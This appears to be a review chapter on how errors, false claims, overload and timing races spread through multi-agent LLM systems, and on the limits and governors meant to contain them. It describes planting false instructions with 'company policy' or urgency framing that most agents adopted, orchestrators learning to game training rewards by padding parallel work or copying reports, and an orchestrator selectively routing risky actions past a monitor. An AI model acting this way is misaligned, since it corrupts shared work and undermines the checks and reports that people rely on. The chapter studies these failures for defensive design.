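Faulty briefs may be fairly common. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates that about one in sixteen handoffs between agents goes off target. At that rate, all four of the shop's briefs would be on target in about 78% of runs. The estimate comes from 1,012 annotated runs of older multi-agent systems, and mostly from how failures rose with the number of handoffs in one of those systems. It is probably too pessimistic, because runs that have gone wrong tend to loop, which adds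 handoffs.

### A false claim as an infection

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a false claim spreads, much as epidemiologists model a disease. It follows one claim through a fixed group of agents, round by round. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

The model has these variables:

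- $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$, and $S(t)$ is the average over all agents.
- $\beta$ is the probability that an agent which has adopted the claim passes it on to a given reader in one round.
- $\delta$ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, for whatever reason.
- $A$ is a table of which agents read which others' output, and $N(i)$ is the set of agents that agent $i$ reads.

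From one round to the next, the probability changes as follows:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1 - s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_{j \in N(i)} \bigl(1 - \beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers agents that already had the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that newly picked it up from at least one of the agents they read. With $\beta = 0.37$, an agent that reads three others which have all adopted the claim picks it up with probability $1 - 0.63^3$, or 75%, in a single round. The researchers again assume independence, so each of the three has a separate chance to pass the claim on.

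When few agents have adopted the claim, the equation becomes nearly linear, and the claim starts to multiply if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

The spectral radius $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly the connections between agents feed back into one another. For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with $m$ subagents, it is $\sqrt{m}$, so going from 4 subagents to 100 raises it from 2 to 10.

The equation fits the average curves from the experiments closely, but the threshold is less useful. The fitted values of $\delta$ lie between 0 and 0.025, which means agents almost never dropped the claim, so nearly any group with feedback exceeds the threshold. A strictly one-way chain has $\rho(A) = 0$ and never exceeds it, although a claim can still pass from one end to the other. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and don't offer it as a calibrated measure of risk.

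In the experiments, researchers planted an outdated notice about a data-source migration in one agent's standing instructions in each of six widely used frameworks. The claim spread one agent at a time in chains, and to all the workers at once in systems with a central agent, after that agent adopted it. It reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some that had a reviewer.

That result should be read cautiously because agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions. When false claims were inserted into ordinary messages instead, almost none reached the final output, although one framework failed on 46.7% of multi-step calculation problems. When the claims came with phrases such as "per company policy" or were presented as urgent security fixes, 77% to 100% got through in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a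 central agent, but LangGraph let through nearly everything, so having a central agent doesn't explain CrewAI's lower rate by itself. An orchestrator's brief is probably more like standing instructions than an ordinary message, since subagents are meant to follow it.

The researchers also compared errors that start at the central agent with errors that start at a worker. In both frameworks with a central agent, that agent's errors reached 100% of the agents. Errors that started at a worker reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The orchestrator seems to contain its subagents' errors well but spread its own very efficiently, because it is directly connected to every agent, while a worker's error has to get past the orchestrator first.

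Xie and colleagues also found that an error affects more work the later it is corrected. When they intervened at the second step of a run, the error had affected 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 3.9 at the sixth step. This measure counts the faulty work that existed before the correction, so it would rise with time in any case and doesn't show that agents resist late corrections. A late correction would still leave more work to redo.

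### Faults that agents recover from

*From Spark to Fire* follows a single kind of error, while *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares five, taken from MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of arithmetic in which each stage uses the previous stage's result, and put a fault into the prompt at one stage. Because every stage has one correct answer, they could see how far each error travelled. They then repeated the test with the same arithmetic presented as a loan application passing through four office roles, and with two other Claude models.

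The table gives the share of runs that ended with the right answer, with 30 runs behind each number.

| Fault | Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic | Sonnet 4.6, loan application | Opus 4.8, arithmetic | Haiku 4.5, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The delegated task is ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The context contains corrupted information | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
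| Subagents' results conflict | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| An agent acts too early | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Claude recovered from the failed tool by doing the sum itself. That works for arithmetic, but an agent whose database connection fails can't work out the missing orders on its own. When the task was ambiguous, Claude sometimes guessed the intended operation. Thirty runs are too few to rank the models on that row, because the 95% interval around Sonnet's 0.30 is 0.13 to 0.47.

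The last three faults leave no error message, and Claude almost never recovered from them. Retrying didn't help because the fault was still in the prompt. Claude made the same mistake again, and the retries only delayed discovery of the fault. Many harnesses automatically retry a failed step, which makes sense after a lost connection but doesn't help when the premise is wrong.

In a further 750 runs, Chen and colleagues varied the length of the chain and counted how many later stages one error corrupted. Excluding tool failures, the average rose from 0.93 in a three-stage chain to 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. The three silent faults corrupted every later stage.

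The researchers warn that they partly built this growth into the test. Each stage needs the number from the stage before, so a wrong number normally spoils every stage after it, and a longer chain has more later stages to spoil. They present the growth only as supporting evidence. They point to two signs that the model's behaviour also matters. On the ambiguous tasks, an error in a five-stage chain corrupted 2.2 of the three later stages on average, and rates changed in the loan version. A single model worked through the whole chain, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when separate agents hand work to one another.

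One small experiment tested the orchestrator's own choices. A router had to decide whether to call a tool, run code, split the task or reason about it. Ten of the 26 cases had missing or misleading labels. A rule that relied on the labels got all ten wrong. Claude read the task descriptions instead and got all ten right, as did a simple program that compared the words of each description with examples. At least some errors at the top of a tree therefore come from relying on the wrong information, and can be fixed without a stronger model.

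The other experiment compared solving a calculation in one step with splitting it into three. Both methods got the right answer on all 20 problems, but the one-step version showed only 37% of the intermediate results. Splitting a task lets a checker inspect more of the work, although it also adds steps where an error can enter.

### Does a hierarchy contain errors or amplify them?

In an early test that favoured hierarchy, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) inserted mistakes into agents' responses in six systems. Their paper, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, reports that performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical structure and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two others. In their hierarchy, one agent stood above two that also talked to each other, so some of the protection may have come from that conversation. They recovered up to 96.4% of the errors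 by letting agents challenge one another's output and adding an inspector that reviewed messages. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, and the worker errors in *From Spark to Fire* suggest that the effect depends heavily on which agent is faulty.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, giving every arrangement a similar computing budget. In the independent arrangement, a final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them.

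| Arrangement | Error amplification, estimated from logs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Peers that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator, with some messages between subagents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the factor of 17.2 from the amount of text in the logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. That ratio couldn't be 17.2, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes the 17.2 and the 4.4 beside its theorem, but neither can be the theorem's ratio, because that ratio can't exceed the number of agents and these teams had at most four.

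The factor also had no statistically significant effect on success once other features of the teams and tasks were accounted for ($p = 0.658$). So the figures are fair evidence that an orchestrator reduces wasted work compared with uncoordinated agents. On correctness, the orchestrated teams beat the independent agents by nine percentage points and matched a single agent.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, the orchestrated teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. The subagents could look at company filings, news and operations separately, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before, the orchestrated teams scored 50.3% lower than a single agent. On terminal tasks they scored 19.2% lower, although the independent agents scored 1.7% higher.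 Kim and colleagues attribute these losses to coordination, which uses up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning. A team can therefore score lower than a single agent even when its orchestrator catches errors.

Their analysis of error types suggests that orchestrators are better at catching omissions and contradictions than numerical errors. Orchestrated teams omitted needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. They contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. Numerical errors fell much less, to 18.3% from a baseline of 20.9% to 24.1%. This pattern would make sense if the orchestrator works mainly by comparing reports, since comparison exposes gaps and contradictions but a wrong number can look as plausible as a right one.

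Rong He makes a theoretical case for hierarchy. A subagent's context disappears when it finishes, along with any mistakes in it, but a mistake in the orchestrator's context stays for the rest of the run. It therefore helps if the orchestrator takes in fewer items. Let $N$ be the number of findings, $k$ the number of levels at which agents combine them, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that any one item is wrong. The probability that the orchestrator's context stays free of errors is then

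$$(1 - \varepsilon)^{N^{1/k}}.$$

At an error rate of 2% per item, an agent that reads all 100 findings itself has a 13% chance of avoiding every error, while an orchestrator that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance.

The improvement generously assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than one finding. If the subagents pass every error on, the ten summaries contain the errors of all 100 findings and the chance is 13% again. Hierarchy helps in this model only to the extent that subagents remove errors or leave them out. They also leave out correct findings, and He estimates that each extra level loses about 46% of what the agents discovered. He also concedes that treating any single error as total failure is too harsh.

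Unsupported claims may even decrease as answers pass between agents, without any orchestrator. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three models answered a factual question in turn, each reading the question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

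The order of the models probably explains much of this fall. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for first place in the chain, and Llama 3's matches the average for third. That would happen if GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always went last. The researchers also found that Llama 3 made the fewest unsupported claims, so the score may have fallen only because the most cautious model went last.

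### Reading reports or checking the world

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the orchestrators had different things to check against. An orchestrator that only reads reports can find a contradiction between two of them, but not an error that all the reports share or one that no other report contradicts. To catch those errors, it needs information from outside the chain of briefs and reports, such as the database, the original document, or the results of a test that runs the code.

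Chen and colleagues tested this almost directly. They let a model look for the fault and correct it, and gave it the correct value from the previous stage. It recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. When they withheld the correct value but still let the model correct errors, recovery fell to 8%, about the same as with no correction at all. The comparison involved only 24 pairs of runs, but the drop is too large to be chance. The model could repair an error when it had something reliable to compare with, but it could rarely detect one just by reasoning more about what it had received.

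Xie and colleagues reached a similar result with a program that screens messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It sends contradicted claims back to the agent that wrote them, and it can look up doubtful claims in a knowledge base. The false claim stayed out of the final output in 89% of runs with the setting that used the fewest tokens and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reread their own messages before sending them. The strictest setting used 57,610 tokens for each usable, uninfected result, while rereading used 12,749.

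Detecting false claims helped little unless the program also blocked them. When it could only detect them, 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The results probably overstate how well the full program would work in practice, because the researchers built the knowledge base and chose the false claims, whereas a shop that moves its orders has no ready-made list of true statements about them.

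The old database is still available, at least until the deletion. A program that compares its records with the copies will find the 1,500 missing orders, whatever the copying subagent reported. But if the orchestrator writes that program from its own plan, the program will skip every order with code 9 and won't find the missing refunds. The comparison has to be based on the owner's instruction to move the order records, which makes no exception for code 9.

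Some jobs don't have such a firm standard to check results against. Kim and colleagues found that orchestrated teams gained only 0.2% over a single agent on web research, where sources are ambiguous and agents could seldom confirm each other's findings. In that kind of work, an orchestrator may have little choice but to compare reports, and it is least likely to find errors in its own brief.

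## Runaway spawning and overload

An agent tree can also fail even when every brief and report in it is accurate. If subagents slow down a system they share, the orchestrator may respond by starting more of them, which slows the system further. The tree may then use up its budget or block a database that other people need.

### How a slow database produces more agents

Suppose the shop's old database can answer 100 queries a second, at 10 milliseconds each. Queries arrive irregularly, so some have to wait. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average response time is

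$$T = \frac{10\ \text{ms}}{1 - \rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of the database's capacity in use. At 80% of capacity a query takes 50 milliseconds on average, and at 95% it takes 200. At 100% the queue grows without end.

The website, the warehouse program and the accounting program send 40 queries a second between them. Five copying subagents send another 8 each, which makes 80. The overload then develops in four steps:

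1. The accounting program starts its monthly report and adds 10 queries a second. The average response time doubles to 100 milliseconds.
2. One copying subagent misses its deadline and reports that its batch has stalled.
3. The orchestrator stops that subagent and splits the batch between two new ones. The database now receives 98 queries a second, and the response time rises to 500 milliseconds.
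4. The other four original subagents miss their deadlines too. If the orchestrator replaces each of them with two, demand reaches 130 queries a second, more than the database can serve.

By then the website is also waiting for the database, and customers can't place orders.

Each agent here acted reasonably. The first subagent was right to report the delay, and splitting a slow batch is a good idea when a job has too few workers. The orchestrator could not tell from the timeout report whether the batch was too big or the database too busy. The failure came from how these decisions combined, which makes it a dynamic failure.

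Retries can overload the database without any new agents. If half of all queries time out and the subagents repeat each one until it succeeds, the database receives twice as many queries for the same work. It may also keep working on a query after the subagent has given up on it. (Repeating an action that changes data can do other damage as well.)

The queue model overstates the danger when agents wait for each answer before sending their next query, because these agents slow down along with the database and take some of the load off it. Short deadlines and replacement agents remove this effect.

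*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar overload among agents that had no orchestrator. The agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Ten such programs could send that many requests in a little over two hours, so the group may have been small.

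Anthropic attributes this kind of failure to conformity. Agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to make the same choice, so they raise their demands together. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its effect to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

These agents were peers. An orchestrator could have given each of them a turn, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent tree would flood the queue. But subagents often can't talk to one another either, and if their briefs don't mention the queue, they are in much the same position as Anthropic's agents.

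### When a tree stops growing by itself

Mathematicians use branching processes to describe populations in which each member produces a random number of others. Suppose each agent in a tree, including the orchestrator, starts $m$ others on average. The tree then has one orchestrator, an expected $m$ subagents below it, $m^2$ below those, and so on. For $m$ below 1, the expected total is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}.$$

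The table also gives the standard deviation, assuming that the number of subagents each agent starts follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts.

| Agents that each agent starts, on average | Expected total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 |
| 1 or more | no finite value | no finite value |

At $m = 0.95$, about 39% of trees consist of the orchestrator alone, while a few contain hundreds of agents, so ten small trees in testing are poor evidence that the next one will be small. At $m = 1$, a tree almost certainly stops growing eventually, but the rare large trees are so large that the expected number of agents is infinite. When $m$ is above 1, some trees never stop growing.

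The overload can push $m$ across this threshold. Suppose a task stalls with probability 0.4, and the agent responsible for it then starts two helpers. Then $m$ is 0.8, and the expected total is 5 agents. If the agents' queries slow the database enough to raise the probability to 0.475, the expected total is 20. At 0.5, $m$ reaches 1 and the expected total is infinite. In a real run $m$ would keep changing, and it would fall if splitting the work made each piece less likely to stall.

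A tree can also grow without end when each agent starts only one other. *LCM* (2026), a paper on managing agents' context, describes an agent that hands its whole task to a subagent with an identical brief. The subagent does the same, and the chain continues without any agent doing the work. The paper's remedy is to require a subagent that starts another to declare which part of the task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. Every handover then shrinks the task, so the chain should end without a fixed limit on depth.

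The paper's evaluation found no runaway delegation. But the rule depends on subagents describing their work accurately, and the chain of delegation can still be long even if the task shrinks at each handover. If each agent passes on half of its task, it takes ten handovers to reduce the task to about a thousandth of its original size. The rule also doesn't limit how many subagents one agent can start.

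### Runaway bills

First-hand reports of runaway spending are easy to find, though more of them describe retry loops than agents spawning more agents. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, each with a quotation from a user or maintainer. Another 47 entries concern missing or inadequate spending controls. Of all 110 entries, 27 involve retry loops, 13 involve contexts that keep growing, and 11 involve delegation to several agents. These counts are approximate because a second rater agreed only moderately with how the entries were classified by cause.

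The largest reported loss was about $2,150, for a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, in a loop that repeatedly compressed the conversation. At least ten similar reports about Claude Code appeared between August and December 2025. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes an agent that kept searching until the user stopped it by hand, after it had used more than 100 million tokens. The user wondered whether it would otherwise have used up the remaining budget. Support refused to refund the charges.

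Khan chose the projects partly because they had such reports, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without cost-related search terms, 12 had relevant entries. Maintainers often fixed a reported fault within days, but Khan found no case where anything prevented an overrun before at least one user paid for it.

### What limits on depth, number and budget change

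A limit on depth makes the tree finite whatever the value of $m$. Claude Code's subagents became able to start their own subagents in June 2026, with a limit of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees" (Anthropic, *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026*, 2026). The system in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a default limit of three. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that OpenAI's Codex CLI lets the model decide when to spawn agents but disables the spawning tools at the maximum depth, so an agent at that level cannot start another even if its context contains an instruction to do so.

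A depth limit alone still allows very large trees. With five levels below the orchestrator, the tree has 63 agents if each agent spawns two subagents, and 111,111 if each spawns ten.

The open-source agent program OpenClaw therefore also limits how many active subagents each agent can have, by default to five. With the default depth limit of five levels, this still permits 3,905 active subagents. OpenClaw separately limits how many of an agent's subagents can execute at the same time, but every agent that starts subagents gets its own allowance, so these allowances multiply too. Limits on each agent can't protect OpenClaw's gateway process from overload because, according to the program's documentation, all the subagents share that one process's resources.

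A single limit on the whole tree, such as Moonshot's maximum of 300 subagents, would be more effective, but it would not limit what those agents do. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents flooded the queue with frequent requests without starting any new agents.

A spending limit covers more kinds of failure, but a shared one is easy to get wrong. Suppose the shop sets a limit of $10 and the tree has spent $9. Five subagents check the balance at the same moment, see $1 left, and each make a call that costs 80 cents, bringing the total to $13. When Khan reproduced this fault, spending exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. It stayed within the limit in all 30 runs with a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and deduct from it. Khan also wrote a budget program in Rust whose rules reject the faulty version before it can run.

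The limit also has to be an amount of money. In Khan's tests, software that counted only steps or calls spent up to about 14 times a dollar limit. Software that added up costs after each call still allowed one call past the limit. Checking before each call avoids this but requires estimating the call's cost, and Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the eventual price. Checking beforehand also can't guarantee the limit for models that bill for hidden reasoning of unpredictable length, as many leading models now do.

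Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that subagents' requests in Claude Code count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. These limits are a last safeguard, because a runaway tree of subagents eventually uses up the user's allowance.

Reaching any of these limits can leave a job half finished. If the shop's budget runs out after the orchestrator has redirected the website but not the warehouse program, new orders go into a database that the warehouse never reads. According to *Inside the Scaffold*, Google's Gemini CLI gives a subagent one final turn to produce its output after its deadline passes. That may save a research subagent's findings, but it may not be enough to complete or reverse a migration.

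### Risk grows with the number of agents

A tree that stays within its budget can still be dangerous because it gives more agents the chance to make a serious mistake. If each of $n$ agents has a probability $q$ of making one irreversible mistake, independently of the others, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If each agent's chance of failing in a run, $q$, is 0.1%, the chance that at least one fails is about 1% with ten agents, 10% with 100, and 26% with 300. A 1% risk with 300 agents would require each agent to fail only about once in 30,000 runs.

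If the agents' mistakes are related, the combined risk can be lower or slightly higher, but it can never exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 30% for the 300 agents. The calculation also assumes that every agent can do irreversible harm. If 290 of them can only read copies, the other ten have a combined risk of 1%.

Molly Wang's *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) bases a method of control on this distinction between starting an agent and giving it the power to act. New subagents begin in a sandbox, an environment where outside controls make the specified harm impossible. This could be a disposable copy of the shop's database with no network connection. Agents can start others there, which uses only computation. A program called the governor must approve any irreversible action and any access that would make one possible.

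The run begins with a harm budget $\delta$, the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe in the whole run. For the $i$-th approved action, the governor deducts a charge $a_i$ that has to satisfy

$$P(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}) \le a_i.$$

Here $H_i$ is the event that the action causes a catastrophe, and $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ is everything the governor could observe before approving it, including how the orchestrator came to select that subagent. The governor refuses any request whose charge exceeds the remaining budget. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then at most

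$$P\Bigl(\bigcup_i H_i\Bigr) \le \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i a_i\Bigr] \le \delta.$$

The proof uses the same rule as before, that the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. So it works for a tree of any size or shape, even when agents fail together.

The shop might set its harm budget at 1%. Redirecting the three programs could use 0.1% each and deleting the old database 0.6%, which leaves 0.1%. If the deletion stops halfway and the orchestrator requests a retry, the governor has to assess the deletion again. It would block the retry if the new assessment were also 0.6%.

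### How far the harm budget can be trusted

The guarantee depends on accurate charges, and Wang doesn't show how to obtain them. A monitoring model's scores aren't enough, even if they are accurate on average. Suppose half of the actions are harmless, the other half cause harm 1% of the time, and the monitor assigns every action a risk of 0.5%. If the orchestrator can recognize the riskier half and submits only those actions for approval, their true risk is 1%, twice the charge.

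Failure rates this low are also hard to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that an action fails at most 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble the cases in which the orchestrator will request the action. Software companies could run that many simulated deployments, but a shop has no comparable record for something it does only once, such as deleting its order database.

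Wang tested the ideas with calculations and a simulation, neither of which used language models. The calculations apply the branching model to agents with the power to act. If each such agent starts $m$ sandboxed candidates on average, and each candidate receives that power with probability $s$, the number that matters is

$$\mathcal{R}_A = ms.$$

An agent can therefore start three candidates on average, and the dangerous part of the tree will not grow without limit as long as fewer than a third of them receive power to act. The next table shows the probability of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the tree. The middle value in the last column comes from Wang's approximate formula.

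| $\mathcal{R}_A$ | Each agent causes a catastrophe with probability 0.5% | Each agent causes a catastrophe with probability 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

In the last row, making each agent 500 times safer hardly reduces the risk of catastrophe. About 51% of those trees never stop growing, and a tree that grows forever eventually contains a catastrophe, however unlikely each agent is to cause one. A depth limit removes this 51% floor on the risk because every tree must then stop growing, but it doesn't by itself make the risk acceptable.

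In the simulation, an orchestrator generated several candidate solutions, gave each an imperfect score, and acted on the one with the highest score. The harm budget was 5%, and each deduction from it was 1%. If the governor made a deduction for every candidate at the start, the orchestrator could generate at most five. If it made a deduction only for the selected candidate, the best number to generate was 14, and the average result after subtracting computing costs rose from 0.697 to 0.737, or about 6%.

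The set-up determines the direction of this result, because charging at the start rules out a sixth candidate. The simulation also assumes that the governor never refunds the charge for a discarded candidate. With refunds, the orchestrator could try more than five candidates by taking them in turn. The simulation illustrates why the timing of the charge matters, but it provides no evidence about how safely real agents would behave.

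The harm budget doesn't prevent overload either. Sandboxed agents can multiply until they use up the computing power, so Wang calls for separate limits on computation and how many agents run at once. The shop would also have to keep sandboxed subagents away from the live database, since even reading from it can slow the website.

### What training an orchestrator can do

Developers can also train an orchestrator to judge when more subagents will help, but they can easily end up rewarding activity that doesn't finish the task sooner. *From Delegation to Coordination* measures a run by its critical path, which is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the longest subagent branch in each parallel round. Suppose an orchestrator takes 10 steps and its four subagents, working in one parallel round, take 20, 20, 20 and 60. The critical path is 70 steps. One agent working alone would need 130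 steps, so the speed-up is about 1.9. If the orchestrator adds four unnecessary subagents to the round that take 60 steps each, the total rises to 370 steps and the calculated speed-up to 5.3, but the critical path is still 70.

*SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as orchestrators and also found that running more subagents at once did not always save more time. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but gained no more speed than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most speed with only a moderate number of subagents.

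Moonshot tried to avoid rewarding pointless activity when it trained Kimi's orchestrator. According to Zhang, one extra reward encouraged parallel work and another discouraged parallel work that served no purpose. Moonshot reduced both to zero during training so that the final orchestrator would pursue the result rather than the extra rewards. When such rewards are withdrawn, the orchestrator can stop spawning subagents altogether. Reducing the rewards in stages lowers that risk.

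When all the agents share one reward, an orchestrator may also learn to send nearly everything to a single subagent that is slightly better than the rest. Zhang found no general remedy for this. When a judge scores individual messages, orchestrators send more of them to collect more reward. They may also copy subagents' reports word for word into the main record, which makes a run appear to progress without adding information.

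None of the methods in Zhang's survey trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains all the agents in a tree together to decide when to delegate, how to divide a task and how to combine the results, but it relies on fixed depth and step limits to bound computation. Learning when to stop matters for overload because retrying a stalled task can slow a shared database for everyone else.

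A trained orchestrator may also direct more subagents in use than it did in training. Moonshot has described training Kimi K2.5 with up to 100 subagents, while K2.6 can direct 300, and Zhang notes that researchers have hardly studied whether skills learned at one team size carry over to another. If each agent's chance of an irreversible mistake stayed at 0.1%, the chance of at least one such mistake would rise from about 10% with 100 agents to 26% with 300. Habits that did no damage in training could also become harmful. For example, an orchestrator might learn to replace each stalled subagent with two when 100 agents leave the database with spare capacity, then overload the same database when it directs 300.

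## Subagents that collide over shared systems and conflicting instructions

Subagents can damage one another's work even when the systems they share have spare capacity. Suppose one of the shop's subagents redirects the website to the new database while another is still copying orders into that database. The website and the copying subagent then change the same records in an unplanned order.

### How timing causes faults

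Database engineers distinguish several faults of this kind:

- In a race condition, the result depends on which of two actions happens first. If the copying subagent finishes before the website switches over, customers can find all their orders; if it finishes afterward, some orders are missing for a while.
- In a lost update, one agent overwrites a change it hasn't seen. A customer saves a new address in the new database, and the copying subagent, which read that order a minute earlier, writes the old address over it.
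- In a stale read, an agent acts on information that has since changed. The redirecting subagent reads that the copy is complete, and switches the website over after the copying subagent has found missing orders and started again.
- In a deadlock, each of two agents waits for something the other holds. The copying subagent has locked the order table and needs the settings file, while the redirecting subagent has locked the settings file and needs the order table.

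*S-Bus* (2026) gives an exact test for one kind of race, in which two agents read the same version of an item and both save changes based on it, without reading the item again after the first save. A program can find this pattern in a log without interpreting the changes, but it can't check whether the final result makes sense.

Ordinary programs have these faults too, but agents leave much more time for them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model reasons for seconds or minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. If other changes to an item arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance that at least one arrives in the time $w$ between an agent's reading and its writing is

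$$1 - e^{-\lambda w}.$$

Suppose customers change the orders in one batch six times an hour. A program that reads the batch and writes it back within 10 milliseconds has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of missing a change. An agent that thinks for two minutes between reading and writing has an 18% chance.

The fault may not appear when somebody repeats the run. Even with identical briefs and code, model calls and queries take slightly different times, so the actions happen in a different order. A fault that occurs in 18% of runs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in any of five repeats. The evidence may also be gone. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), an agent investigating database incidents had access to all 406,000 lines of code, but only the running system's state recorded the order of events, so the agent's wrong explanations fitted everything it could see.

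### When each step looks correct

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two agents did what they were told and still produced a dangerous result. The agents worked on a cluster, a group of servers that runs many services. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of geo, one of the three services. The copy would later receive a small share of real traffic.

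Agent A listed the services before the trial copy existed. Agent B read geo's version 4.5 seconds into the run and used that version to create the trial copy at 6.1 seconds. Agent A repaired geo and the other two services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still running the bad version. The copy triggered no alarm because it was not yet receiving traffic.

The agents would have done no harm if one had finished before the other started. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the bad trial copy and repaired it. Engineers call a run serializable if its result matches some order in which the agents took turns, and this run was not serializable because its result matched neither order.

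Agent A's final check listed the trial copy, but A decided the copy was outside the job. A more inquisitive agent might have looked at the copy's version. Lyu and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that a stronger model would have acted no differently, because each step was correct when the agent took it.

Yang and colleagues think that many failures usually blamed on poor communication are really timing faults, and they cite MAST's figure of 36.9% for misalignment between agents as support. That figure probably includes failures that timing didn't cause. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, the bird and the background would have clashed whichever subagent finished first.

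### A commit that included other agents' deletions

A small case from July 2026 involved Git, the program most software developers use to record versions of their files. Adding a file in Git places it in a staging area called the index, and an ordinary commit records everything in the index, whoever put it there.

The narrator of *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* sent a subagent to work in a repository and warned it to check the index before committing. A few minutes later, the narrator added two files in the same repository and committed without checking. Two other agents had staged deletions affecting 32 files as part of unfinished work, and the commit recorded those too.

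The narrator, who made the careless commit minutes after writing down the correct rule, appears to be the person in charge of the agents. The narrator writes the briefs and authorizes merges, and in another post on the same site, *Two vendors, one standard* (2026), "I" is the human who designs the work and assigns it to models.

Nothing was lost, because the agents had already checked that the deleted material was in its replacement files, and their other edits were still outside the index. The only damage was a commit that mixed unrelated work under one message. The damage could have been worse if a deletion had depended on a replacement that wasn't ready.

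The narrator skipped the check because a two-file documentation change felt safe, and concluded that the check has to happen every time. Software could enforce this by refusing any commit that contains files the committer didn't add. This is one person's account, but the problem comes from how Git normally works, so others who run several agents in one repository can expect it too.

### Swarms that built a game

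Anthropic tested how well larger groups share a software project. It gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. The experiment used five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

One prompt told the agents to form teams. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

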